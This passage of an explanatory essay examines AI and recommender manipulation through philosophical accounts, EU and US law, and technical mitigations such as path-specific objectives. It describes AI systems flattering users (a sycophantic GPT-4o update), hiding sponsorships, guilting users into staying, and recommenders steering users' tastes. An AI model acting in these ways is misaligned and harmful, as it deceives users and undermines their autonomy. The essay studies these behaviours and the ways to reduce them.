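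The drawback of this definition is that it is very broad. Under it, parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining are manipulating her, and so are officials who set a default because it works better than a leaflet. Klenk accepts both results, because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, as with young children. The job candidate probably chose the suit for its effect too, so the definition seems to cover a standard example of harmless influence. If manipulation is this common and often acceptable, critics who call something manipulative still have to explain what is wrong with it.

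### The argument over nudges

Nudges have been the main test case for these accounts. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation. The patient is more likely to agree to it than if the surgeon says that 10 per cent die, although both statements report the same fact. The surgeon deceives nobody and applies no pressure, but still exploits a quirk in how people judge risks.

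Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that systematically exploiting quirks in how people make decisions threatens their control over their own choices, even if every option stays open. On this view, a nudge is more troubling than a plain statement of the facts because it influences a person's decision without giving them anything to consider.

Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to mention one figure first, just as a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia answers with an example in which passengers on a packed underground train can't avoid bumping into one another. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes, making the rival late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but Jones is still responsible for this bump. A ranked feed likewise has to put something first, but the company is still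 responsible if it chooses an order to keep people watching.

The story does not show that all deliberate ordering is wrong, since Jones acted against his rival's interests and the surgeon may be acting in the patient's. Sunstein has argued that a nudge can be justified even when it is manipulative. He thus treats whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is acceptable as separate questions, which people often confuse. In a 2025 book he proposes a right against manipulation and discusses "sludge", his word for making an action needlessly hard in order to discourage it.

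### Four axes for AI systems

These accounts mostly describe one person influencing another, whereas Carroll, Chan and colleagues started from AI systems. They identified four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on, each of which is hard to measure: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They did not settle on one definition.

Reading an AI system's reward function is not enough to find every incentive to influence people, because a language model can also learn manipulative phrasing from novels and websites. Causal diagrams can help find these incentives, but whoever draws one has to decide how to separate a user's beliefs from their preferences, and the system may not represent people in those terms. Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive, since an untrained system with random parameters could, with a tiny probability, behave manipulatively.

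**Intent.** Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they stress that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. This axis is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by chance, since a definition without it could be too broad. For example, if a feed shows someone a harmful video as part of a random test, the choice may be covert, harmful and good for the feed's score, but it looks more like an accident than manipulation.

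**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people about this, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and a question about manipulation may prompt them to say yes. They could instead test how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour, though even the designers of large recommenders might do badly on such a test.

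Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that when a person knows about an influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Zaire's case is a problem for this argument. She knows about the advertisements and doesn't welcome them, but they leave all her options open, so they don't fit the same paper's description of coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one.

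Under one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires choosing a baseline and judging which changes are bad for people, which are also difficulties in measuring preference shifts. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people tend not to change a default. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their deliberation.

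Defining all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the need to judge harm, but it would also include influence that is useful and that people can ask for. For example, a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster is meant to change what they believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want and whether they approve of the changes afterwards, though they accept that this doesn't remove every value judgement.

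### What it would take for software to intend something

Intent is the most disputed axis, and researchers have tried to define it without referring to feelings or consciousness. Carroll, Chan and colleagues summarise two proposals. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's test, roughly, is that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to do better:

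EU(chosen action) ≥ EU(*a*) for every available action *a*

EU is expected utility, calculated with the agent's own model of the world and its own utility function. Henry Ashton's most basic definition, which draws on criminal law, concerns results. A system intends a result through an action if four things are true:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe when the result occurs.
3. It foresees that the action will cause the result.
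4. The result benefits it.

The invented feed with a calm item and an outrageous one shows how the tests differ. Suppose the ten-step system accurately models how the user's tastes change. It could show her calm items, but it shows outrageous ones throughout because it predicts 5.9 clicks instead of 3.0. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, that action is intended. But so is a next-click system's choice of the calm item, which has 0.3 expected clicks compared with 0.2 for the outrageous one. As summarised, the test identifies which actions a system intended, but not which of their effects it intended.

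Ashton's definition can separate the two systems. The ten-step system predicts that the user's taste for outrage will rise, gains clicks from the rise and can observe it, at least indirectly, through how often she clicks. By this definition, it therefore intends to change her taste. A next-click system that drifts into showing outrage does not intend the change, because it gains nothing from her later tastes.

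A third version is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer wrote the fixed rule "always outrage" and kept it because it won a ten-step A/B test. The rule involves no foresight, so it fails Ashton's test, although it shows the user the same ten items as the planning system. Any foresight would have to come from the people who ran the experiment.

Many real systems are just as hard to judge. A recommender trained with Q-learning may contain no explicit prediction of how the user will change, and language models don't come with a readable model of the world either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will eventually help.

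Another approach is to look at how a system's behaviour depends on its effects. Under one definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The ten-step feed fits this definition because it would show calm items if it had trained on users whose tastes never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison to define user tampering. The fixed rule would not change by itself, but a company that repeated its A/B test on such users would replace it. In that case, the adaptive system is the company together with its testing process.

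### Manipulation without a manipulator

Even a perfect test of intent would not settle whether manipulation requires intent. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation, like a crime, has a mental element. The manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, and must show too little concern for them as a person who makes their own decisions, but need not intend to *manipulate*. Kate Manne also allows the motive to be unconscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but Manne still judges her behaviour manipulative. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) explains that Noggle's definition likewise requires intentional influence. On such views, software that affects people without anyone intending it does not manipulate them, though it may wrong them in some other way.

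Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson make the opposing case in "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They look for a definition of manipulation that does not depend on the manipulator's mind. They start from Barnhill's account, which describes only the influence, as one that directly causes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of ideals, typically against her own interests.

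Manipulation can't be defined by its effects alone, because accidents can have the same effects. If Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for one, the mud gives her a false belief and needless anxiety, but it doesn't manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add a necessary condition. A behaviour or feature that influences people is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence partly explains why it occurs. An advertisement in a Facebook user's feed meets this condition, since it appears there partly because it is likely to make her click. The mud doesn't, because its tendency to worry people plays no part in why it is on the pavement.

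This condition covers the outrage rule that was kept after an A/B test, even though the rule makes no predictions. It also covers a chatbot that learned to flatter because flattery earned good ratings. It may cover the pre-ticked box that a language model copies into a new online shop, if such boxes became common in the training data because they worked on shoppers.

The drifting feed shows the user outrage because she tends to click on it, so its influence on her clicks meets the condition. Outrage also changes her tastes, but the feed doesn't show it for that reason, so its influence on her tastes doesn't meet the condition. Anyone who applies the condition therefore has to say which influence they mean.

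Influence can meet the condition without being manipulative. A helpful search result meets it, since the result appears near the top partly because people tend to click on it. Dropping the requirement of intent therefore doesn't settle whether manipulation is trickery, pressure or something else, because a definition still has to specify what is wrong with the influence.

Pepp and colleagues also consider treating talk of manipulative machines as a useful figure of speech, as when people say that a crime scene "suggests" something. They prefer to ask which concept of manipulation would serve people best. They think a concept that leaves out intent would help regulators find repeated, systematic sources of harmful influence without making fallible judgements about anyone's state of mind.

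Klenk reaches a similar position in two ways. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post from his series on online manipulation, replaces intentional influence with "non-accidental" influence. YouTube's recommender counts as non-accidental because its function, maximising engagement, explains its effect on users. In the 2022 chapter, Klenk instead asks what it is to *be* manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a robot, Othello's belief about his wife would still have been manipulated. If the belief had come from a bad dream, the story would still be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him.

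By this second argument, an outrage feed manipulated its user only if she suffered an injustice, but people who disagree about whether it manipulated her will probably disagree about that too.

There is also a reason to keep intent as a condition of manipulation. A person who ignores someone's reasons could have paid attention to them, which is partly why the victim resents it. Ranking software cannot, so calling it "careless" may be no more accurate than calling mud careless. Barnhill, in her own chapter of the 2022 collection, doubts that deciding what counts as manipulation is the most productive task for philosophers. She would rather ask what worries people about a particular influence and whether the worry is justified. The Cardiff post replies that a shared label lets people make general rules for cases too numerous to judge one by one.

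The two sides disagree more about software than about companies. A firm that rewards viewing time intends people to keep watching. If the firm has good evidence that many of them regret it and continues anyway, it seems to show the lack of concern that Baron describes, whether or not its code intends anything. The dispute matters more when nobody at the company foresaw the effect, as may have been true of the GPT-4o update at first. The update could have met Pepp and colleagues' condition from the day it launched. On Baron's view, OpenAI might have been negligent, but it is much less clear that the company manipulated anyone before it learned what the model was doing.

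### Small effects and concentrated power

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that judging influence one person at a time misses much of what is wrong with it. They study "automated influence", in which software collects data about people and uses it to target attempts to change their behaviour. They accept that some of this manipulates individuals, and they think manipulation can be open, since many mental shortcuts affect even people who know about them. But they consider the wrong fairly minor for most people, because an advertisement has a small chance of changing what someone does and the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary purchase.

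An influence that is unlikely to change any one person's decision can still have a large effect across a population. Suppose a political campaign targets a million voters, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being persuaded to stay at home on election day. The election would lose about 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". They argue that a low chance of success makes the attempt less disrespectful to each person, although anyone whose decision it does change loses just as much autonomy. Their main objection is that a small number of people can affect so many others.

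They add that only the technology companies know how well the methods work. Everyone else has to guess, and a wrong guess can also do damage, because people who believe that software controls their opponents' opinions have little reason to debate them.

Benn and Lazar object to something close to performative power, which is Hardt and colleagues' measure of how far a firm *could* move people on average. A firm can have a lot of this power before it wrongs anyone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether any single advertisement is manipulative. Benn and Lazar also think that no individual has a personal right to a particular distribution of power, so a community has to decide together which distribution it wants. This is difficult because most ways of controlling the companies give more power either to governments or to the companies themselves.

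Benn and Lazar's view of individual effects now looks less secure, because it rests mainly on evidence about targeted advertising. In a chatbot experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose sponsored e-books by 34 percentage points. The e-books were cheap, so the experiment does not show a comparable effect on important decisions. But small average effects can also hide serious individual ones. Someone whose delusion a chatbot confirmed has a strong individual complaint, however rare such cases are. Benn and Lazar say something similar about people whose view of the world has been badly distorted by recommendation algorithms. The argument about power therefore works best as an addition to the accounts of manipulation, not a replacement for them.

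### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare when they all face the same cases. The details matter, so each case needs some assumptions:

- **Pension default:** an employer enrols new staff in a pension, tells them so on their first day, explains why and gives them a one-page form for opting out.
- **Ranked feed:** a video app orders clips by expected viewing time. Users know that it personalises the feed but not how.
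- **Concealed sponsorship:** a shop tells its chatbot to favour certain books. The chatbot praises them, adds caveats to the others and doesn't mention the sponsorship.
- **Sycophantic assistant:** a chatbot tells the man who left the family dinner that he was right. Nobody told it to, but training rewarded agreement.
- **Guilt at goodbye:** a companion app answers a farewell by claiming that it exists only for the user.

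The column on deliberation uses Sunstein's definition, which allows for degrees. The last column matters to anyone who thinks that manipulation requires intent.

| Case | Fails to engage deliberation | Hidden | Trickery | Pressure | Careless | Did someone intend the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension default | A little | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Ranked feed | Often a lot | Partly | Sometimes | No | Yes, if a function counts as an aim | Longer viewing, but perhaps not its effects |
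| Concealed sponsorship | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sycophantic assistant | Somewhat | Mostly | If he was wrong | No | Yes, if a function counts as an aim | Perhaps not |
| Guilt at goodbye | A lot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Accounts of manipulation agree most strongly that concealed sponsorship qualifies, because it is hidden, it draws readers' attention to the wrong things, and someone ordered it. Only the account that defines manipulation as pressure excludes it, and few writers claim that pressure is the only form of manipulation. An app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is nearly as clear a case. The influence isn't hidden, because the user can see what the message is trying to do, but that seems to be a weakness of the hidden-influence account rather than a defence of the app. If the reply came from training rather than from a designer, those who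 think manipulation requires intent would need to know whether the company was aware of it.

None of the accounts gives a strong reason to condemn the pension default. Klenk's definition probably includes it, since the employer chose a default because it works, but he doesn't treat that as a criticism. The employer's explanation also gives staff reasons that the default alone would not. If the employer moved the form to the fourth page of a website and stopped mentioning it, the default would become largely hidden and would exploit people's inertia much more seriously, because leaving would be harder.

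Whether a feed's ranking counts as manipulation depends on both the viewer and the theory of manipulation. The same ranking can give one person the evening he wanted and exploit the weakness of another who has been trying to stop watching. The second case is manipulation if the ranking's function can take the place of an intention, and a different kind of harm if it can't.

The accounts disagree most about the sycophantic assistant, because its answer may be true. Suppose the man's brother really did behave badly at dinner. The chatbot has then given the man a correct belief, so by an objective standard it hasn't tricked him. On Klenk's account the chatbot is still at fault, provided a function can count as an aim, because it would have agreed with the man whatever had happened. The man can't tell this from the answer, which would have read much the same if he had behaved badly himself.

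## What does the law prohibit, and does intent matter?

Regulators need a test for manipulation before they can fine a company for it, even if philosophers leave the definition open. In the EU, the AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, and the Digital Services Act makes large online platforms assess and reduce the risks their designs create. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate addictive features and deceptive interfaces in consumer products generally. None of the three requires proof that anyone meant to cause harm, but each deals with intent differently.

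### The ban in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the act's prohibitions started to apply on 2 February 2025. They cover putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they can apply both to the developer of a chatbot and to a shop that adds the chatbot to its website. To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish five things:

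1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. They have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

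Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a woman that an investment offer closes in ten minutes, and she puts her savings into it. The false deadline is a deceptive technique that impairs her decision by leaving her no time to check the offer. If she would otherwise have kept the money in the bank and she loses most of it, all five conditions are met. If the same false deadline sells her a €5 phone case, the harm is too small for the AI Act, although consumer law still applies.

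Article 5(1)(b) contains a related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It might cover cases like the payday-loan test, in which most models recommended a high-cost lender to someone in severe financial trouble.

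Prohibited influence does not always have to be hidden, although Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, describes both bans as concerned with covert influence. The act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, also mention manipulative techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so a "Sponsored" label would not automatically protect a company.

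### A system that learned to manipulate

The words "or the effect" seem to make intent irrelevant, and the recitals confirm that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. But the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, which seems to require intent. A company whose chatbot learned to flatter people could argue that it did not intend to manipulate or deceive them.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, make this argument hard to sustain. The Commission expects providers not to release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. A chatbot is used to manipulate when someone tells it to frighten customers into buying insurance, and it behaves manipulatively when it does this without instructions. One example in the guidelines is a general-purpose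 chatbot that may use manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission expects its provider to take precautions before release, such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls.

Under the guidelines, the ban can therefore cover a system that learned to manipulate people, even if nobody taught it to. This fits the text of the act if "purposefully" describes what a technique is for rather than what a person intended. The guidelines are not binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes, so a court could still read the word more narrowly.

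Foreseeability matters more than intent here. Providers have to guard against harmful behaviour only if it is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. What counts as foreseeable changes as evidence accumulates. In early 2025, a company might have been surprised that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings made its chatbot sycophantic. Now that OpenAI has publicly described this happening with GPT-4o, another company would find it much harder to claim it didn't foresee the problem.

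The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and allows developers to experiment with manipulative techniques before a product reaches the market. Training a model on simulated users to see whether it learns to deceive them, as Williams and colleagues did, would presumably qualify. The exclusion for pre-market research does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not use it to justify testing manipulative messages on its customers.

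### Putting a ranked feed through the test

An AI system that ranks video clips by expected viewing time is not an obvious case of prohibited manipulation. The ranking is not subliminal, because viewers see every clip. Whether it is "purposefully manipulative" may depend on what the company knows. The case for calling it that is weak if engineers chose viewing time as a rough measure of interest, but stronger if they discovered that the feed works best on people who are trying to stop watching and kept it for that reason.

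It is easier to show an effect on behaviour than to show which technique caused it. The American phone study measured the effect of TikTok as a whole, but an authority would need evidence about the particular techniques it objected to. The best evidence would probably come from the company's own experiments, in which some users get a different ranking.

The prohibition is also hard to apply because it requires that a person's ability to make an *informed* decision be impaired. Someone who watches until half past twelve may know the time, how the feed works and that she will be tired tomorrow, so her problem is a lack of self-control rather than of information. The recital about techniques that people can't resist supports counting this as an impairment, but the requirement's wording fits deception better than compulsion.

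The harm also has to be significant. Losing 35 minutes of sleep a week probably isn't significant harm, although the recitals allow for harms that accumulate over time. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* concludes that addictive designs need to be assessed case by case against a high threshold of harm.

An ordinary engagement-ranked feed would therefore probably not be prohibited. A feed that shows a 15-year-old with an eating disorder more and more videos about extreme dieting would be much harder to defend, because the potential harm is serious and her age makes Article 5(1)(b) relevant. The authority would still have to show that the feed exploited her vulnerability and distorted her behaviour, rather than showing her videos she would have looked for anyway.

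A feed that passes this test may still be unlawful. According to the Commission's guidelines, other EU laws may prohibit a practice that the AI Act allows.

### Interfaces and risks under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services that carry other people's content, including social networks, video platforms and marketplaces. Article 25 bans platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach doesn't require significant harm. It doesn't require intent either, since the recitals describe dark patterns as practices that impair users' decisions "either on purpose or in effect".

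However, Article 25 has a large exception for practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. A marketplace that uses a fake countdown to sell shoes is mainly a matter for consumer law, and a misleading request for personal data is mainly a matter for data protection law.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria that determine what their recommender systems show users, and why some criteria count for more than others. If a platform offers several kinds of ranking, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, but they do not have to make it the default.

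The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which also apply only to the very large services. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks from how their services work, including serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These measures can include changing the recommender.

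These duties avoid several difficulties in the AI Act. A regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or prove that it changed a particular person's decision. The duties also cover steering that nobody intended. If a feed drifts towards material that makes some users anxious, the company has to look for that risk and deal with it, even if training gave the system no incentive to influence anyone.

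### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in 2024. The app has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that the app's addictive design breaks the DSA. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission considered that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm its users.

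The investigation drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act* reports that investigators found the screen-time tools easy to ignore and the parental controls too complex. TikTok rejected the assessment as completely false.

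In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, as Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports. On 24 July the Commission also criticised TikTok's settings for minors, which let them make their accounts public so that people without a TikTok account can see their posts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) calls for changes to the default settings of such accounts.

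The findings of 6 November 2026 cover TikTok's ranking of videos in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads to more of the same. TikTok has a "not interested" button and measures to make the feed more varied. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that the Commission considers both ineffective, partly because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.

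Suppose, for example, that a user presses "not interested" on a dieting video, which takes 1 point off the score of similar videos. She then watches the next two to the end, out of worry or habit, and each viewing adds 2 points. Dieting videos now score 3 points higher than before she pressed the button, because the system gives more weight to what she watches than to what she says she wants.

The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok has the right to reply before the Commission confirms its findings. If the Commission does confirm them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

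No final decision in these cases had been reported by the end of November 2026, so they show how the Commission reads the DSA but not whether the courts will uphold that reading. Two other cases have gone further, but neither settled whether engagement ranking breaks the law. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos in its TikTok Lite app. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the platform's blue tick deceptive. Anyone could buy the tick, but users could take it to mean that X had checked who was behind an account.

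### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are insufficient to prevent harmful design. Its rules for platforms do not cover many products that steer people, such as a language app that counts streaks or a streaming service that shows only licensed films. Technology companies dispute the need for another EU law. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing legislation already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

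On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would apply to companies of all kinds that sell to EU consumers. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state had to write into national law. The act would apply directly across the EU. It is not yet law, and its wording may change.

#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists some dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including pre-ticked boxes for extra purchases, fake notifications and false claims about how many people are buying something. The Commission could add to this list as designs change.

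For practices on the list, the effect on a particular customer would not matter. A shop whose language model copied a pre-ticked box from older websites would break the rule even if its owner had never thought about it. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that the list also includes repeatedly asking people to reconsider when they try to cancel, so many "Are you sure?" screens could become illegal.

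#### The switch for addictive features

Article 17 would apply to products whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. Adults would have to be able to switch off four kinds of feature, which Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) describes:

- autoplay and other uninterrupted content without regular breaks;
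- notifications that have nothing to do with the user's own activity;
- rewards for using the product at set times or more often;
- features that simulate personal relationships.

Companies should not offer these features to minors at all. A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would govern addictive design for minors on services such as social networks and AI companions.

The proposal does not define when use becomes compulsive or excessive, which leaves room for companies and regulators to disagree. It is clearer about intent, because foreseeable effects count even if nobody wanted them. National Law Review suggests that a company's own records may decide whether an effect was foreseeable, since a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that it did not foresee the increase. The A/B test that led a company to keep the invented "always outrage" rule would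 be such evidence, although extra clicks alone would not prove compulsive use.

The proposal would also give regulators better access to such evidence. Under Article 34, a court or regulator could require a company to explain how a practice works and how it affects consumers, and could hold a failure to answer against it. To enforce the rule on addictive features, an authority would not have to prove that a feature was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions, whereas under the AI Act it has to prove both the distortion and the harm.

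#### Staying on an app as a decision

Consumer law mostly protects "transactional decisions", a term that suggests buying something. A free app can profit from its users' attention without selling them anything, so its owner might argue that these protections don't apply when someone just keeps scrolling. Article 3(3) of the proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this interpretation had already emerged under the old directive.

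The change could matter for companion apps. Suppose a user says goodbye and the app falsely claims to have an important message, so she stays for five more minutes. The false claim could count as a misleading practice even though she buys nothing, because it has caused a transactional decision. Using guilt to keep her there could also be prohibited, because the proposal bans undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's choice.

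The proposal also takes a broader view of vulnerability than the AI Act, which refers to age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. According to Sibony and colleagues, the proposal's Article 5(3) recognises that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. A man who relies on a companion app after his wife's death may not fit any of the AI Act's categories, but he could well count as vulnerable under the proposal.

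#### Chatbots that take commissions

Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as an AI agent that books a flight. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose the payment and get the user's confirmation, even if she has told it to buy things without asking. An agent that failed to disclose a sponsorship, as models often did in the flight-booking experiment, would break this rule.

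A chatbot that only recommends products, and leaves the purchase to the user, seems to fall outside Article 26. The general rules would still forbid it to conceal a commercial purpose if this could change what people decide to buy. Neither Article 26 nor the general rules would stop it from disclosing the sponsorship and then praising the sponsored product more warmly than its rivals. The e-book experiment suggests that such praise remains effective after disclosure.

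#### The argument over opting out

The proposal's critics object mainly that addictive features would stay on until users switch them off. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called this a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, said it puts all the responsibility on users, even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. Her group wants these features to stay off until a user agrees to them, and recommendations to be non-personalised by default.

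Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have a choice. Many people who watch television series with autoplay on do want it. But they would still have a choice if autoplay were off by default, since they could switch it on in a few seconds. The proposal bans pre-ticked boxes for extra purchases because people tend to leave defaults alone, yet it relies on people changing the default for addictive features. One difference is that a pre-ticked box can cost money, but someone who already struggles to close an app may lose sleep because of its defaults.

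The four features in Article 17 do not include ranking by engagement. A user could turn off autoplay and notifications and still have a feed that orders videos by how long she is likely to watch. The DSA would remain the main law on recommender systems, and its requirement to offer a version without profiling applies only to the largest services.

Sibony and colleagues complain that the name is misleading because the act would also replace the rules for offline shops. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not just the digital ones.

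The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must now form their positions and negotiate a final text with the Commission. techUK, in *The Digital Fairness Act*, expects this to take many months. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. National authorities could impose fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's turnover in their country, and the Commission could impose up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in the largest cases. The Commission estimates that its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026).

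### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on manipulative AI or addictive design. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and on more specific laws, including one on online subscriptions. In 2023 it sued Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling needlessly difficult. According to the complaint, Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

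Amazon settled with the FTC in September 2025 for $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Under US law, a practice can be deceptive even if nobody meant to deceive. But to obtain a civil penalty in a case like this, the FTC has to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances imply it knew. Intent therefore affects how much a company may have to pay more than whether it broke the law.

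Families, school districts and state governments have brought most of the cases about addictive design. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so these plaintiffs challenge the product's design, including endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had started using their platforms as a child. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so she did not have to prove that either company wanted to harm her. Both companies disputed the verdict, which does not bind the courts that will hear thousands of similar claims.

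## How can unwanted steering be reduced?

Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so the steps it could have taken to reduce unwanted steering matter. A company could change what training rewards, which signals the system learns from, what users can control, or how a chatbot presents its advice. The evidence for changing the reward comes mostly from theory and simulation, while some of the other remedies have been tested on people.

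### Shorter planning horizons

The simplest change is to make the system count only near-term reward. In the invented feed with a calm item and an outrageous one, a system that counts reward only from the next two clicks gets no extra reward for teaching the user to like outrage.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* explains why shortening a system's planning horizon helps only partly. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence, because a system that counts reward over five steps can't learn a plan that needs six. It also removes the incentive for other kinds. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist by showing him videos. He hates the first conspiracy video, so the system loses 100 points, but after that he wants more, and the system gains 100 points for each one. The influence therefore produces a net gain only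 if the system counts at least three videos.

A short horizon encourages clickbait, though, because the resulting loss of trust comes too late to count. No single horizon deals with both clickbait and unwanted steering, so the designer has to judge which is worse on a particular service. A short horizon also makes systems less useful. For example, a language tutor optimised only for results on the next exercise gains nothing by setting a hard one that will help the learner next week.

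### Ignoring reward that comes from changing the user

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but stops it from gaining by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a system's environment "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Nobody wants to write a reward function for the correct beliefs, so the method removes the incentive to influence them at all:

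1. Choose a default action, such as a random recommendation.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would develop after that action.
3. Score every possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed in that way, whatever the action would really do to it.

The system maximises the expected value of U(*a*, Z_*ā*), where *a* is the action, *ā* is the default and Z is the delicate state. In the invented feed, the default is to show calm items, which leaves the user's taste for outrage at 0.2. At that level, ten outrageous items score 2.0 clicks and ten calm ones score 3.0, so even a system that plans ten steps ahead shows the calm item.

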